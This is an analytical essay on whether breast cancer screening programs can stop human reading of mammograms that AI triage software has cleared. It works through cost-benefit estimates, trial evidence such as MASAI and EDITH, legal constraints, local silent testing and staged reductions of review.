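A program that keeps human review while it waits for better evidence continues to pay readers and recall some healthy women, but it also catches a few cancers that the software missed. A manager can compare the two options by estimating what would change in a year if review were removed.

### Gains and losses at the target site

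Suppose a breast screening program sees 50,000 women a year, and two radiologists each spend about a minute reading every mammogram. Its software would clear 30,000 of the examinations, and the manager is considering leaving those unread. Based on results elsewhere, the manager expects that for every 1,000 cleared examinations, readers would make 5 false recalls and find 0.15 cancers.

| Effect of leaving cleared examinations unread | Best estimate per year | Plausible range |
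|---|---|---|
| Reading time released | 1,000 hours | 500 to 1,500 |
| False recalls avoided | 150 | 60 to 360 |
| Cancers missed that readers would have found | 4.5 | 1.5 to 13.5 |

Adding these up requires a common unit, such as one false recall:

**Net benefit = false recalls avoided + v × hours released − w × cancers missed**

Suppose the program values an hour of a radiologist's time at 0.1 false recalls (v = 0.1) and counts the harm of a missed cancer as equal to 50 false recalls (w = 50). On the best estimates, the net benefit of removing review is 150 + 100 − 225, or 25 false recalls a year, so removal is slightly better. If the program would miss only 1.5 cancers, the net benefit rises to 175. If it would miss 13.5, removal does net harm equal to 425 false recalls.

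The uncertainty can reverse the decision, because the number of missed cancers could be much higher than the best estimate but not much lower. If the manager gives the middle figure a 50% chance and the two extremes 25% each, the expected number of missed cancers is 6 and the expected net benefit of removing review is −50. Averaging over the possibilities therefore favors keeping review, even though the best estimates alone favor removing it.

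The manager would do better to find out the true number before deciding whether to remove review. The manager would then remove it in the two favorable cases and keep it in the third, for an average gain equivalent to avoiding about 56 false recalls a year. With v at 0.1, that is worth about 560 hours of a radiologist's time a year, which is a reason to pay for a local check.

The value of released time depends on whether the program can use it. *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, in Clinical Services Journal, describes an NHS trial that used AI to prioritize chest X-rays at five hospitals. The median times to a cancer diagnosis, 44 and 46 days, did not differ significantly. One of the researchers blamed delays after the X-rays were read, such as waits for a CT scan or a clinic appointment. A screening program with the same bottleneck should set v close to zero.

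An insurer can compare what review saves with what it costs. If 7 in 1,000 cleared claims are fraudulent, reviewers catch 30% of those, and each one caught saves $5,000, review saves an average of $10.50 per claim. If review costs $20 per claim, it loses money unless it also deters enough people from filing false claims.

### Why the same margin can allow more harm elsewhere

When a program relies on a trial's non-inferiority result, the same percentage margin can allow more extra cancers there than it did in the trial. MASAI's 20% margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. In a program with 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, perhaps because it screens every three years, a 20% margin would allow 0.6 extra per 1,000.

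The difference is large across a whole country. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At that scale, 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women is about 740 a year, and 0.6 is about 1,260.

To keep the limit at 0.35 per 1,000, the target program would need a relative margin of about 12%. MASAI's result would not meet that margin, because its confidence interval extended to 18% more interval cancers. MASAI's best estimate was a reduction, so missing the margin does not predict harm. But a program should convert a trial's margin and confidence interval into its own number of cancers before it accepts a finding of non-inferiority.

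### The case for acting on outside evidence

Waiting to remove review has serious drawbacks where radiologists are scarce. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports a 29% shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK and cites a prediction that it will reach 39% by 2029. As president of the Royal College of Radiologists, the specialty's professional body, Katharine Halliday called on the UK to "urgently embrace" AI. Hologic, which makes mammography machines and has a commercial interest, told the UK's screening advisers in 2021 that the shortage ruled out "business as usual".

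Reading AI-cleared examinations is also a slow way to find cancer. At 0.15 cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations and two minutes per examination, radiologists spend about 220 hours reading for every cancer they find. They might find more cancers by spending those hours on flagged examinations or in assessment clinics.

The randomized trial in Sweden and simulations at four UK centers all found that AI could replace much of the second reading with little or no loss. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) reports that in a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations, triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Dropping only the second reading would save at most half, so a 70% cut means that nobody would read most of the examinations.

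Supporters can add that drugs don't usually need a new trial in every hospital. Doctors prescribe them based on trials in other countries, and patients would be worse off if doctors didn't.

The comparison to drugs is flawed because a screening program supplies part of the intervention itself. Its readers, machines and arbitration rules all affect the value of review. The agreement between programs is also limited. It mostly concerns going from two readers to one, and the Norwegian study used examinations that radiologists had already read, so nobody's care depended on the software.

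The shortage supports adding AI more clearly than it supports removing people. If AI support finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, each year of delay in the UK would postpone the detection of about 2,100 cancers, some of them harmless. But a program can get much of that benefit while people still read every examination, as Aberdeen did when senior readers rechecked the examinations the software had flagged. This approach can't save much staff time.

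### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that harm from removing review would be slow to appear and hard to detect. Suppose women with cleared examinations have 0.8 interval cancers per 1,000. If the 0.15 cancers per 1,000 that readers used to find all became interval cancers, the rate would rise to 0.95 per 1,000. A study would need about 610,000 cleared examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The program in the example clears 30,000 a year, so it could do harm for decades without detecting it in its own interval cancer figures.

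Removing review is also hard to reverse. In the example, 12 radiologists might share 100,000 readings a year. If no one reads the cleared examinations, 40,000 remain. That is enough work for only eight radiologists if the program requires each to do at least 5,000, as the large English trial of double reading did. If the program later restores review, it may have to replace the other four, and in the UK a replacement needs five years of specialty training after qualifying as a doctor and gaining some general experience.

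This argument is weaker where reader positions are already vacant, because the change would not remove anyone from them. It is strongest where the change would shrink a fully staffed team.

MASAI's researchers take a middle position. In the Lancet's press text, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), trial leader Kristina Lång suggests that wide use of AI could reduce radiologists' workload and help find more cancers early. But she also wants programs to use tested tools and monitor them continuously, because AI may affect regional and national programs differently. First author Jessie Gommers says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every examination.

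The strongest evidence of benefit in the press text is that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups is about 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain the difference.

The Royal College of Radiologists has welcomed research on AI but does not treat AI as a substitute for staff. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, its response to the start of a large English trial, the college warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. It also argues, in a joint statement with two other professional bodies, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, that AI must "enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". The college represents people whose jobs are at stake, though they have less to fear from automation than most because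 so many posts are vacant.

*Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, a 2025 editorial by Lee and Hannah Milch, lists better detection, fewer recalls and a more efficient workflow as the aims of AI in mammography. These aims can conflict. The Córdoba trial saved most of the reading time and found more cancers but recalled too many women, so a program short of readers and a program short of clinic appointments could draw opposite conclusions from it.

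### England's choice: the EDITH trial

England decided to run its own trial. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026. It has £10 million in public funding and a target of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes three groups. In the control group, two people read each mammogram. In the second group, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. In the third, AI sorts the mammograms before anyone reads them. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read the rest, all knowing the AI's result. Disagreements and all examinations with a very high score go to arbitration.

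The third group resembles MASAI's AI group, so the trial is partly a test of whether the Swedish result holds in England.

| | MASAI | EDITH, group sorted by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual age of women | 40 to 80 | 50 to 70 |
| Time between screens | Up to two years | Three years |
| Share of women the program recalls | About 2% | About 4% |
| Units reading the mammograms | 1 | About 30 |
| AI products | 1 | Several, one per center |
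| Highest scores | Readers recall unless clearly a false alarm | Always go to arbitration |

These differences are good reasons for a new trial, and the UK's advisers had raised similar concerns before MASAI reported. In its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021), the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for breast screening. It noted that AI's performance varied between settings, that the UK had no good studies, and that nobody knew how readers would behave with AI. Hologic had proposed introducing AI gradually, starting with triage. The committee doubted that this was feasible, because each use of AI raises its own problems and needs its own studies first.

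The UK National Screening Committee (2023) later invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation. The Aberdeen study has since filled some of the gaps the committee identified, according to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Two people still read each mammogram in ordinary UK screening, and Zhang reports that the NHS will change this only if evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective.

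The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* states that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", although the trial is supposed to test whether it does.

EDITH randomly assigns each center one AI product. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that there would be five products, but The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a Ghanaian newspaper's summary of later BBC reporting, reports four companies. With four products, each would have seven or eight centers. That is enough to compare the products roughly, but not to estimate precisely how much results vary between centers using the same product. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will also run all the products on the same stored mammograms and compare their accuracy by type of mammography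 machine.

The team did use the Swedish result for planning. It chose one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as the smallest improvement worth having, to match the difference in MASAI's early results. That would raise the Swedish control group's detection rate by 20%, but would raise the English centers' rate, 8.6 per 1,000 in Cooper and colleagues' data, by only about 12%. For recalls, the margin is 2 extra women per 1,000, a rise of about 5% in England and 10% in Sweden.

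EDITH randomizes clinic days rather than radiologists, so radiologists may carry reading habits from one group to the other, as they may have in MASAI. The team plans to study how reading changes with experience, time on task and the AI threshold.

The main analysis will come before anyone can count interval cancers. If recruitment ends in November 2028, as registered, the last women will not complete three years of follow-up until late 2031. Because at least one person reads every image, even a clear success would support removing one of two readers but not all human review.

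Capio St. Göran's Hospital in Stockholm already uses a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG, for mammograms, rather than waiting for further trials (Karolinska Institutet, 2026). Karin Dembrower, a radiologist there, says that every algorithm does well in its manufacturer's own studies, and that it is essential to evaluate an algorithm independently in the setting where it will be used.

### What does the law allow?

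The European Union's AI Act does not require a person to check every case. It classes most medical AI that needs outside certification as high-risk, and Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

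Two other sets of rules matter sooner. A device's certificate covers the purpose its manufacturer declares, so a program can't assume that software certified to assist radiologists may also clear women by itself. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone, although it allows exceptions, such as when national law authorizes the decision. A screening program would need legal advice on whether a normal result counts as such a decision.

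The AI Act does not govern British screening, and Scotland's diabetic eye program already relies on automated clearance.

### What silent running can and cannot show

A site where people still read every image can learn a lot without a new trial by running the software silently, provided it tests the exact version and threshold it plans to use. Within weeks, it can see how many cases the software flags on each machine and how often the software fails to process an image. The London services found this way that their threshold was too low, and tuberculosis programs have needed similar local calibration.

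The site should choose its threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. The UK committee was similarly concerned that developers might try many versions on a single national test set and keep the best one.

Silent running also shows which of the cancers found by readers the software would have cleared. For a program that plans to leave cleared examinations unread, this is close to a direct measurement of the cancers it would miss at screening. The readers did not know the software's results, so those results could not have made them less careful.

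Silent running is much less informative for a program that plans to keep one reader and replace the other with AI. It cannot show whether the remaining reader would become less careful, follow false marks or recall fewer women without a colleague. It also cannot show how arbitration panels will respond to the AI's false alarms, or whether the clinic will use the freed hours. Cancers that both the readers and the software miss stay undetected until women develop symptoms or return for their next screen. In fraud review, claimants still believe that someone is checking, so silent running does not test deterrence.

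During the start-up phase at EDITH's centers, two people read each mammogram as usual but may take the AI's result into account, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This helps staff get used to the software, but it also means their decisions aren't independent of the AI.

### How many cleared cases does a site need to review?

Suppose a program will leave cleared examinations unread only if it is 95% confident that readers would find fewer than 0.3 cancers per 1,000 of them. If the true rate were 0.3 per 1,000, the chance of finding no cancers in n examinations would be about e^(−0.0003n), which falls to 5% when n is about 10,000. If readers find one or two cancers, the program needs a larger sample to be equally confident.

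| Most cancers readers may find | Examinations needed | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.13 per 1,000 | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.04 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 27% | 67% |
| 1 | 15,800 | 39% | 87% |
| 2 | 21,000 | 49% | 95% |

The true rates in the last two columns are those that readers achieved in PRAIM's AI group and at the ten Norwegian centers when the software cleared half of the examinations. At PRAIM's rate, a program would fail the smallest test nearly three times out of four, even though that rate is well below the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test of about 48,000 examinations that allows up to eight cancers.

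The program has to fix the sample size in advance. If it checks the results after 10,000 examinations, extends the sample to 15,800 because readers found a cancer, and then extends it to 21,000 because they found a second, the chance of wrongly passing at a true rate of 0.3 per 1,000 rises from 5% to about 9%.

The limit should reflect how the program itself weighs missed cancers against false recalls. The example at the start treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 50 false recalls, so review of cleared examinations breaks even at about 0.17 cancers per 1,000. With that as the limit, every sample size in the table would have to be 1.8 times as large. A limit of 0.3 per 1,000 would suit a program that considers a missed cancer as bad as about 28 false recalls.

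Readers may skim a list they know the software has cleared, so the program can mix cleared and flagged examinations and hide the scores. It can also add old mammograms with known cancers to measure how many its readers catch.

### Removing review in stages

After a successful silent run, a program can have people read only a random sample of the cleared examinations. It might start with half and later drop to 10%. The sample needs to be random because the cases that look most doubtful would not represent the unread ones.

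Checking only a small sample of cleared examinations can delay the discovery of a rise in missed cancers. With 30,000 cleared examinations a year, a 10% sample contains 3,000, so collecting 10,000 takes more than three years. Suppose a software update raises the rate from 0.15 to 0.6 cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations. Readers of the sample would find about two in a year, with a 17% chance of finding none. In the same year, about 16 cancers that readers could have found would go unnoticed in the unread examinations.

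The program therefore also needs faster ways to detect problems. It can check the share of flagged cases every week and compare the old and new software versions on the same images before accepting an update. Ten similar programs could also pool their samples to review a combined 30,000 examinations a year, although one site could perform badly while the average stayed good.

A written rule for restoring review is useful only if the program still has enough staff to do the reviewing. During the early stages, the program should keep enough readers to resume full reading, which means giving up part of the savings for a year or two.

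### When is removal justified?

One program's result comes closest to justifying the removal of review at another site when the program tested removing the same step with the same software version, and when results varied little across several other sites. The target site's cases should fall within the range those sites covered, and the harm should be tolerable even at the unfavorable end of the prediction interval. It also helps if mistakes come to light quickly and the site can restore review. A Swedish program that uses AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram comes fairly close if it has the same machines as MASAI and similarly experienced radiologists. Even there, running the software for a few weeks without acting on its output would take little effort and could reveal a threshold that doesn't suit the site.

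A site needs a local check when the trial tested the same comparison the site is considering, but the site has different machines, a different prevalence or a newer version of the software. These differences mainly change what the algorithm misses, so the site can usually assess them by running the software without acting on its results and having people review the cases it cleared. A small site that can't collect enough cases can pool them with other sites or keep human review.

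A new trial is needed when the result depends on how people will behave in a situation that nobody has tested. Examples are a reader who now works without a second reader, a judge who starts to see risk scores, and claimants who learn that an insurer has stopped checking. The need for a trial also grows with the size of the program. An error that leads to 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 women means 10 a year in a program that screens 50,000, but 420 a year across the UK. A country therefore has far more reason than a single hospital to pay for a trial before removing review.

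Leaving AI-cleared mammograms unread does not yet meet the first standard anywhere. The best evidence comes from past examinations and from the Córdoba trial, in which every woman still had the standard reading. The first program to stop reading these mammograms should do so in stages, keep a random sample under review, and publish the results to give the next program better evidence.
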